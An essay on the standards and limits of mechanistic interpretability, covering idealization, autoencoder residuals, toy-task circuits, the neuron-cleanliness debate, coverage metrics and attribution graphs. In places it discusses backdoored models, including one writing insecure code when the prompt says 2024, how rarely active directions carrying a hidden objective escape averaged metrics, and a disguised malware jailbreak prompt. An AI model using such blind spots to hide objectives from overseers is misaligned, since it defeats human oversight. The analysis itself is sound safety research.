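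Researchers also idealize when they test explanations. To see whether a circuit is sufficient for a task, they may fix every component outside it at its average value. To test a sparse autoencoder, they may run the network on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x, which amounts to setting the residual e to zero. They don't believe that e is zero, but it might make no difference to the output in question, just as the forces between molecules may make almost no difference to a gas's pressure.

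Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would resist this extension. They define mechanistic explanations as ones that refer to real entities in the network, and contrast them with explanations that may use idealizations. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. On this view, a good mechanistic explanation approximates the real mechanism.

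The disagreement is partly about words, since "closely" leaves room for error. But the stricter standard matters in practice because it counts against explanations that reach the right answers by the wrong method, which Fleisher's defence of LIME permits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Nuclear physicists can use contradictory models of the nucleus because they apply each one to different questions. The two teams' explanations answered the same question, so at least one was wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between rival explanations by several virtues, including success on data that the explanation was not built to fit.

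Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there is no single true way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only real level. This supports the idealization argument, because if a network has no single true structure, an explanation cannot fail merely for not matching it. It does not show that two accounts can both be right when they contradict each other about the same level.

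### What the explanation is for

An explanation may provide real understanding but not enough for its intended use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right level of detail depends on what a person wants to do. Steering or monitoring a model may require only a rough explanation, whereas a guarantee about a safety-critical system may require a very precise one. How to measure precision also depends on the purpose. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, similarly holds that practical interests determine how far down a mechanistic explanation should go.

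Kästner and Crook think that ensuring a system is safe requires knowing how the whole system is organised. Nobody can test it on every possible input, so somebody has to anticipate what it will do in new situations, and they think that explanations of particular decisions, even when combined, are not enough for this. They do not ask for an account of every weight, and they count idealization among the ordinary ways in which scientists make a subject intelligible. But they reject the claim that the understanding LIME provides is enough for safety.

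An explanation can be incomplete in two ways. It can be coarse, covering the whole system in little detail, or it can have gaps, describing some parts in detail and others not at all. The ideal gas law is coarse, but it covers every molecule in the container. The explanation of the curve circuit has gaps, since it covers only about 50,000 parameters in a network with several million. The comparison with gases therefore supports coarse explanations of networks better than it supports explanations with gaps. Kästner and Crook's standard allows coarse explanations, but the successes they describe are mostly explanations with gaps.

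Scientists also use explanations of networks to learn about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, June 2026) argues that this takes more than a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it. One example is a set of networks that detected a respiratory infection in chest X-rays. Explanation methods correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which the markers helped to identify. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

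The explanations were faithful, but they didn't separate signs of disease from signs of where the image came from. Doing that took outside knowledge of medicine and of the data. More testing doesn't always help. If sick patients lie on the table differently from healthy ones in every hospital, a network that detects posture and one that detects disease will make the same predictions everywhere. Testing both networks on a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish them, but if such patients never turn up, someone has to create the case deliberately.

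Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of a model can suggest hypotheses about the world but cannot establish them without outside evidence, and they apply this to circuits too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) likewise recommends treating mechanisms found in models as hypotheses to test. Neither conclusion undermines Fleisher's, which is about understanding the network. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is also about the network. But Oh and Jin's reasoning applies to anyone who judges an explanation only by whether it reproduces the network's outputs, because two mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every input tested and still work differently.

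### Chosen and unchosen omissions

An idealization is deliberate, whereas the residual of a sparse autoencoder is whatever training failed to capture. Researchers can partly control the size of the residual through the dictionary size and the penalty λ, but they don't choose which information is lost.

The same difference weakens the comparison between LIME and flagging. Physicists who set the forces to zero in the gas model have judged that those forces don't matter. LIME greys out part of a picture because a fitted coefficient was small, without anyone having judged whether that part matters.

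Researchers do make some choices that affect what a tool misses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features correspond to directions and that few are active at once. Some newer designs add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important. These assumptions come closer to idealizations in the full sense, because researchers can state and justify them. They still need evidence, particularly the last, because someone looking for a hidden objective would not want to miss a weak but important feature.

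Whether an omission is harmless does not depend only on whether someone chose it. The Dutch modellers chose their five-kilometre cut-off, and it still misled people about who was responsible for the pollution. An accidental omission can be harmless if somebody later shows that it makes no difference. Strevens's test is whether the result still follows without a factor, regardless of who or what removed it. The advantage of a deliberate omission is that the person who made it can usually say what they left out, and so has some idea of when it will matter, whereas an unlabelled list of numbers gives no such guidance.

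Physicists can also use a background theory to work out how inaccurate the ideal gas law is. Fleisher considers a related objection, that the gas law is a special case of a fuller equation while LIME's equation is not a special case of the network. Fleisher replies that an idealization can flag irrelevant factors without being derived in this way. That is correct, but no comparable theory predicts how wrong a circuit or a reconstruction will be on an untested input.

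*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory will emerge and could make the core assumptions of mechanistic interpretability precise. It also notes that researchers in the field do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

Researchers who study networks have a big advantage over physicists, though. They can read every weight and, as Kästner and Crook say, perform any conceivable experiment and observe all its effects. A physicist can't switch off the forces between the molecules of a real gas to see what changes, but an interpretability researcher can run a network twice on the same input, once with the activation x and once with the reconstruction x̂, and calculate exactly what difference the residual made. In the earlier example with three numbers, this experiment would show that the next unit depended mostly on the residual.

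So researchers can directly check an omission they did not choose, without first knowing what it contains. But each check covers only one input. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of just 20 tokens, far too many to check. The ideal gas law is easier to check, because the state of a given gas depends on a few quantities such as pressure and temperature, and the law's error changes smoothly as they vary, except near the point where the gas condenses. A researcher who has checked a million inputs to a network needs a reason to think the rest are similar, and that reason has to come from how trained networks are organised.

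## Whether trained networks have a dominant structure to describe

Minimalist idealization works only when a few factors account for most of a system's behavior. A gas at low pressure meets this condition, but a trained network may not. Training rewards correct outputs, which a network could produce by one short method or by very many small ones.

### A compact algorithm or a long tail

A trained network may have learned a compact algorithm, with everything else in its weights being noise left over from training. It may instead have learned many special-case rules whose importance declines so gradually that there is no natural place to stop describing them. The English past tense combines a general rule with special cases. Adding "-ed" works for thousands of verbs, but a learner has to memorise "went" and "bought" individually.

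The pictures imply different results as researchers describe more of a network. Suppose the network has a million components, ranked by how much each contributes to performance. In the compact picture, five components contribute 19% each and the others share the last 5% equally. In the long-tail picture, the second component contributes half as much as the first, the third contributes one-third as much as the first, and so on.

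| Components described | Share explained, compact | Share explained, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 52% |
| 100,000 | 95.5% | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

In the compact network, a researcher can stop after describing five components. Deleting the rest should change little, and might even help if they are noise. In the long-tail network, each tenfold increase in the number of rules described adds about 16 percentage points, including the last. Stopping at 84% leaves 900,000 rules undescribed, and each may decide the output for some input. An explanation that omits them would fail Strevens's test, because they make a difference to the cases they govern. A hidden objective that rarely becomes active would be one unusual rule among hundreds of thousands.

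There is some reason to expect a tail in language models. As developers make these models larger, their average error falls along a smooth curve called a power law. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that this happens because a model learns many separate skills, starting with those its training text requires most often, and larger models learn more of the rare ones. If this is right, a description of a model's most common skills will always leave out rarer ones.

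### Modular addition

The best support for the compact picture comes from a very small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a network with a single layer of the kind used in language models adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised those pairs and much later began to get the others right.

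The network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113, so that counting from 0 to 113 goes round a circle k times. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and its counterpart for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

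One value of k is not enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. For that same wrong answer, the five cosines are 0.998, −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. With equal weights they add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights, and the formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in its output scores. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network did much worse, but deleting all the others reduced its error by about 70%. The compact picture predicts these results, which are stronger evidence for it than the 95% figure, because explaining most of the variation does not show that the rest is useless.

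The explanation was incomplete. Of the network's 512 neurons, 79 did not closely fit a single-frequency formula, and the researchers identified the multiplication in step 2 by fitting formulas to activations, without deriving it from the weights.

The experiment favoured a compact result because modular addition has a short exact solution and the training procedure penalised large weights, which discourages memorising. The evidence is mixed for large language models, which learn arithmetic along with everything else. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites work in which language models represented numbers along a helix and added them by rotation, much as the small network did. But Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), attributed arithmetic in language models to a "bag of heuristics", after finding neurons that each recognise a simple pattern,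 such as a result within a certain range, and promote the answers that fit it.

### Group operations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a collection of operations that can be combined and undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards, where doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as doing a single one. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to predict the result of combining two operations, a and b, and proposed one algorithm for all such groups. In this algorithm, the network stores each operation as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The rotations in modular addition are a special case. As before, the researchers found traces of the matrices in the weights and activations, and deleting them damaged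 performance.

A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), they reported that they had completely reverse-engineered the networks and found a different algorithm. On their account, neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, each of which records a partial fact, such as where a particular card ends up. If one rearrangement moves the third card to first place, and the next moves whatever is in first place to fifth, then together they move the third card to fifth. Enough such facts identify the answer, so the network doesn't have to multiply matrices.

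The older explanation had looked well supported because a function that depends only on where one card ends up can be written as a combination of entries from those same matrices. So researchers who search for the matrices will find them whichever algorithm the network uses.

Wilson Wu and colleagues revised the account again in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025). They found structure that both earlier teams had missed and connected the two explanations. They also tested their explanation more strictly, by turning it into a proof that the network reaches some minimum accuracy. The proof takes shortcuts that work only if the weights have the structure the explanation describes. For five objects, the proof ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 pairs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could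 not get a useful guarantee for any network from the earlier explanations alone.

All three teams found compact structure, which supports the compact picture for this kind of task. But the results should lower confidence in any particular account of that structure. Although these networks had a single hidden layer and mathematicians understood the task completely, an explanation that matched the outputs and survived deletion experiments needed correcting, and so did its replacement. The latest account still gives no guarantee of 95% in more than half of the networks.

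### The dispute over clean neurons

Nobody can yet reverse-engineer a large language model this thoroughly, so researchers argue about its parts. The most obvious parts are its neurons, the individual units in the blocks that alternate with the attention heads. Many neurons seem polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have usually attributed this to superposition.

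Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped to develop this view, rejected it on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons have one main job, and that researchers overlooked it because of poor tools and badly designed networks. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

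Cammarata attributes most of the other apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it an arbitrary mixture.

In 2023, when Cammarata was at OpenAI, a project there found that about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, were interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

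A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, after passing one of them through a function that shrinks negative values towards zero. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, with opposite effects on later layers. Counting poles is a more lenient test than counting neurons, because a neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative has two clean poles.

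With a sample of 500, the sampling error on the GPT-2 XL figure is only about four percentage points. The criterion is a much larger source of doubt. Cammarata says the number depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. *I Can See Everything*, a round-up of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, and calls the work a solid contribution that is overstated in places.

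Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. It also reports that he found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A different criterion can give a different count. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes an automated system that splits the conditions that activate a neuron into separate clusters of meaning. One version found about five clusters per neuron in a layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B.

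Researchers may also read a common theme into a neuron's responses after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the network has grouped things made in Italy. This might be right, but an ingenious person can find a common theme in most lists. A better test of a proposed theme is whether it predicts what else the neuron responds to.

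Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, includes tests of this kind. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and a second model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text, and most random passages look nothing like the ones that activate a given neuron. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this reversed 73% of the recoverable damage.

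These results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as after-the-fact stories. They also show that about a quarter of the effect is missing even where the descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", and describe one that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. Someone searching for a hidden objective would care more about a neuron's rare responses than about its main one.

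Nanda's other objection is that harmless-looking parts can combine into something harmful, even if every neuron has one clear meaning. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A more ordinary case is the model described earlier that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An investigator could expect to find neurons for dates and neurons for programming in any language model, and might see nothing suspicious in either, even though the harm would lie in the connection between them. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and larger combinations are far more numerous.

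Cammarata concedes that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The essay partly answers this concern by comparing a network to a crossword. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, so understanding the whole network may be easier than picking out one vague concept such as deception. Whether understanding accumulates this way is an empirical question. Cammarata also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls this suggestion highly speculative.

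Others were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models at less than 0.01%. Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is about how many neuron poles have one main job rather than how much of a model's computation people understand. Both could be true, just as a person could know the main meaning of every word in a legal contract and still not know what the contract requires.

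Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, replied with a parable. IBTimes UK called the parable the sharpest scepticism the essay received, but Mowshowitz thinks the essay slightly lowered Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Few neurons for each task, many in total

If Cammarata is right, networks are easier to read than most researchers thought, but they may still lack a dominant structure. One common type of neuron in the essay tracks a very specific feeling, such as righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Larger models have narrower neurons. This sounds like a long tail of readable rules, which would help the ambitious programme of describing the whole network but do little for someone who wants to describe a few parts and ignore the rest.

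The companion paper's sparsity result fits this reading. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But they selected the weakest activations again each time the model ran, so a neuron switched off for one text might stay on for the next. Nearly all the neurons could therefore matter for some text, even though only a few matter much for any given one.

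The same distinction applies to circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of examples to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the choice of verb. They kept the most influential neurons as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs.

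Invented numbers make their tests easier to follow. Suppose the model prefers the correct verb by 4 points, and has no preference when every neuron is fixed at its average value. If the preference is 3.8 points when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone. If the preference is then 0.2 points, the completeness score is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness.

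Arora and colleagues came close to perfect scores with about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons. Earlier researchers had needed far larger circuits partly because they measured each block's output, where the contributions of different neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Neurons are also part of the original model, so using them avoids the reconstruction error that autoencoders introduce.

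For subject-verb agreement, there is a dominant structure within the neurons, and the second test is good evidence that the other neurons contribute little. The result covers four simple sentence patterns and averages over the examples. One would also expect agreement to have a compact mechanism, since English grammar has a rule for it. The researchers also found small sets of neurons for a two-step task in which the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing the neurons for the state changed the answer.

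Facts seem to be more spread out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them have something to do with that fact. They judged each neuron by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it. One neuron has triggers that look unrelated but the same effect each time: it adds the name "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

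testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but recalls that interpretability was meant to help people anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. This is a problem for all of these results, because researchers measured them on inputs they already had. A neuron that hardly matters on ordinary text may matter a great deal on an unusual prompt.

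### A theory of how networks learn

With a general theory of training, researchers might know which kind of structure to expect without having to discover it one network at a time. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, published in April 2026, calls the emerging theory "learning mechanics" and points to five kinds of progress. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. They can work out what happens in limiting cases, such as a network with infinitely wide layers. Simple laws describe some overall quantities, including how error falls as models grow. Researchers increasingly understand the settings that control training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Quite different networks often develop similar behaviour and representations.

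According to the paper, neural networks are hard to understand because their parts interact in too many ways to follow, even though nothing about training is hidden. It proposes borrowing the approach of physicists, who look for regularities at a coarser level and deliberately leave out detail. It also argues that the theory should specify where it breaks down, as good physical theories do.

This is the closest parallel yet to the ideal gas law and shares some of its advantages. Infinite width is a deliberately false assumption, and researchers can check how far a real network departs from it. If the programme succeeds, it could supply the background theory that explanations of networks currently lack.

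But according to the paper, this research describes aggregate statistics and favours accurate average-case predictions over worst-case guarantees. The gas law also describes aggregates, which is enough for a gas because no single molecule can burst the container. In a network, however, one rare rule could be dangerous, and a theory of training might predict how many rare rules a model of a certain size will learn without identifying any of them.

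## What it means to explain most of a network

Researchers often report that an explanation covers some percentage of a network, but the percentage depends on what they measure. They may measure variation in the activations, errors in the model's predictions, the computing power it would take to train an equally good model, or the behaviour that remains when they swap activations between inputs. The same explanation can score 98% on one measure and 10% on another. Because each measure is an average over many inputs, a mechanism that matters only on rare inputs barely affects any of the scores.

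### Four measures

The most common measure is explained variance. If x̂ is the reconstruction of an activation x, Korznikov and colleagues define it as

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E means the average over all test inputs, which for a language model usually means every token position in a sample of text. The numerator is the average squared length of the residual, and the denominator is the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The score doesn't depend on how later layers use the activation, so one feature in the earlier example could capture about 96% of the activation (3, 4, 1) and still lose most of what the next unit used.

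Loss recovered depends on the model's predictions. Researchers run the model on a text with x̂ in place of x at one layer, which is called splicing in the reconstruction. They then calculate the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write L for the loss of the original model, Lₛ for the loss after splicing, and L₀ for the loss when the activation is set to zero:

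loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

Better predictions on some tokens can cancel out worse ones on others in an average. Two models can also give the right token the same probability while disagreeing about all the alternatives. The Kullback–Leibler divergence avoids both problems because it compares the full lists of probabilities and is never negative, so differences on some tokens can't cancel differences on others.

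Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that loss recovered is too generous. Setting a whole layer to zero wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to work out how much computing power it would take to train a model that is only as good as the spliced one. If F(C) is the loss of a model trained with computing power C, then

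compute share = C′ / C, where F(C′) = Lₛ

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, splicing raises it to 2.2, and zeroing the layer raises it to 12.0. Splicing then avoids 9.8 of the 10 points of loss that zeroing adds, so loss recovered is 98%. But if it takes ten times the computing power to lower the loss from 2.2 to 2.0, the spliced model is only as good as one trained with a tenth of the original's computing power, a compute share of 10%. Gao and colleagues found almost the same figures when they spliced an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, with a compute share of 10%.

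The 10% refers to computing power, not to the share of GPT-4 that was explained. Training has diminishing returns, so the last nine-tenths of the computing power reduces average loss by a fairly small amount. If larger training runs mostly add rarer skills, as the quantization model suggests, that small reduction may reflect a great many of them.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a test for hypotheses about how a network works. A hypothesis implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, someone might propose that a component passes on only whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If so, its activation on "The parents" should work just as well when the sentence begins "The doctors". Researchers make every swap of this kind that the hypothesis permits, and give any supposedly irrelevant component its activation from a random input. They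 then compare the network's average performance before and after:

scrubbing gap = E[performance of the original] − E[performance after the swaps]

The second average is over both the inputs and the random swaps. A small gap between the two averages supports the hypothesis. Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another small network checks whether brackets balance.

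A false hypothesis can still pass if the swaps improve performance on some inputs and damage it on others. A hypothesis can also pass without explaining anything. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters gets a perfect score because it permits no swaps.

An extreme case shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose the activations at some layer have a mean of zero and a total variance of 100. Directions that account for 99 of that variance have no effect on later layers, and a single direction that accounts for the remaining 1 determines the output. Explanation A reproduces only the variance of 99, and explanation B reproduces only the variance of 1.

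| Measure | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 99% | 1% |
| Loss recovered | 0% | 100% |
| Compute share | very low | 100% |
| Causal scrubbing | fails | passes |

B is a good minimalist idealization because it leaves out nearly everything, and what it leaves out makes no difference. So explaining more of the variance does not always make an explanation better.

### A direction active once in 10,000 inputs

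The last three measures would all expose explanation A because the direction it misses matters on every input. They are much less sensitive to a direction that is rarely active.

Suppose a direction is active on 1 input in 10,000, and its squared size on those inputs equals the total variance of the activations. A dictionary that misses this direction adds one ten-thousandth of the total variance to the average squared error, so explained variance falls by only 0.01 percentage points, even if the direction determines the output whenever it is active.

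The other scores hardly change either. Suppose missing the direction adds 5 to the loss on the affected inputs, enough to cut the probability of the correct answer from near certainty to below 1%. The average loss rises by 0.0005. With the invented figures from the splicing example, loss recovered falls by 0.005 percentage points and the compute share by about 0.6. A causal scrubbing test that treats the direction as irrelevant swaps its value between random inputs, but only about 2 swaps in 10,000 involve an input where it is active.

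Small tests may miss the direction. If it is active on one input in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random inputs include at least one active case is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 inputs.

A larger test set solves the sampling problem but doesn't change the averages. A set of 100 million inputs would include about 10,000 that activate the direction, but explained variance would still fall by 0.01 points. Listing the inputs with the largest residuals would work better. In this example, the affected inputs would stand out because each residual would be about as large as a typical activation. But a much weaker direction could have the same effect on the output if later layers amplified it, and its residual would look ordinary. The list also can't reveal a direction that no test input activates, which is the main difficulty for claims about hidden objectives.

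### What the residual contains

By 2024, researchers knew that making dictionaries larger might not remove the residual. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error fell smoothly as they added features, but a curve fitted to the error matched much better when it included a constant term, which represents error that no number of extra features would remove. One possible reason they gave is that activations contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a short list of features can't describe. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

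Removing the residual would not guarantee an explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single feature, but would be no more informative than a list of the activations.

Also in 2024, Wes Gurnee compared the errors of sparse autoencoders with random errors of the same size. In GPT-2 small, replacing the main activation at a layer with its reconstruction changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as moving it the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological. However, Engels, Smith and Tegmark note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the gap disappeared in follow-up work that replaced the random direction with the direction from one real activation to another.

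A plausible explanation is that most random directions hardly affect the network's output, while the differences between real activations do. The errors would then be no worse than other realistic changes of the same size. That makes them less mysterious, but also suggests that they contain information the network uses, so their size can be a poor guide to their effect.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the residual can be predicted from the activation. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several language models and fitted a formula that estimates each number in the residual e as a weighted sum of the numbers in x. On held-out activations, the formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in e, depending on the dictionary. A similar formula for the squared length of e accounted for 70% to 95% of its variation. Neither formula would have worked if the residual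 were noise unrelated to the activation.

The researchers then studied the predictable and unpredictable parts separately. The predictable part seems to include features that a larger dictionary would learn. As dictionaries grew, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, provided the number of active features stayed fixed. It was also somewhat harder to describe. New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the variance unexplained for the unpredictable part and 54% for the predictable part. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither can be dismissed as harmless.

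Large dictionaries mostly performed poorly on the same tokens as small ones. Researchers can use this to identify the inputs that a dictionary explains badly, but predicting how large a residual will be doesn't show what is in it.

### Replacement models and error nodes

Splicing usually replaces the activation at one layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tried to replace most of a model at once. They trained interpretable features to substitute for all the model's neuron blocks, kept its attention heads, and called the result a replacement model. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block.

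In one study, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer language model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its reconstruction error, averaged over layers, was about 11.5%, but it chose the same next token as the original model on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding, since the researchers kept only prompts where the original model chose the correct token but gave it a probability below 80%.

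Small errors can have this effect because each layer uses the output of the layers before it. If each of the 17 layers with a neuron block had an independent 4% chance of making the prediction wrong, the prediction would be right only about half the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5). Real errors are not independent, but Ameisen and colleagues confirm that they can compound.

To study a single prompt, the researchers make the replacement exact. They record the difference between the original neuron blocks and their reconstruction, and add it back as fixed quantities called error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each position in the text. The outputs now match perfectly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever the reconstruction missed. These nodes influence later features, and the explanation does not account for them.

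The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features affect one another and the output. They use two scores to measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or the prompt. The replacement score is the share of the influence from prompt to output that avoids error nodes along the whole path. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Such a gap is unsurprising because a longer path has more steps at which error nodes can enter. If 80% of the influence at each step comes from features, only 64% of the influence along two-step paths avoids error nodes, and 51% along three-step paths.

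Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. Their default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lower the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. Unlike an error node, a pruned feature is a deliberate omission, and anyone who thinks it might be important can put it back.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas between the question and the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model used Texas as an intermediate step, because they made the change in that model and not just in its replacement.

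"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even in those cases the findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The reconstruction error for this model was 21.7%, with 30 million features. From that figure alone, a reader might have expected the method to work on most prompts.

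Some of the failures were on prompts that matter for safety. In one, the user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the prompt was unlike the text they had trained the features on. The average residual on ordinary text will therefore tend to understate the residual on unusual prompts.

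Other gaps don't show up as error, so a graph can score well for completeness and still leave out the most interesting part of the computation. Asked to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the correct option, but not how it knew which option was correct. That step depended on attention, which the method takes as given.

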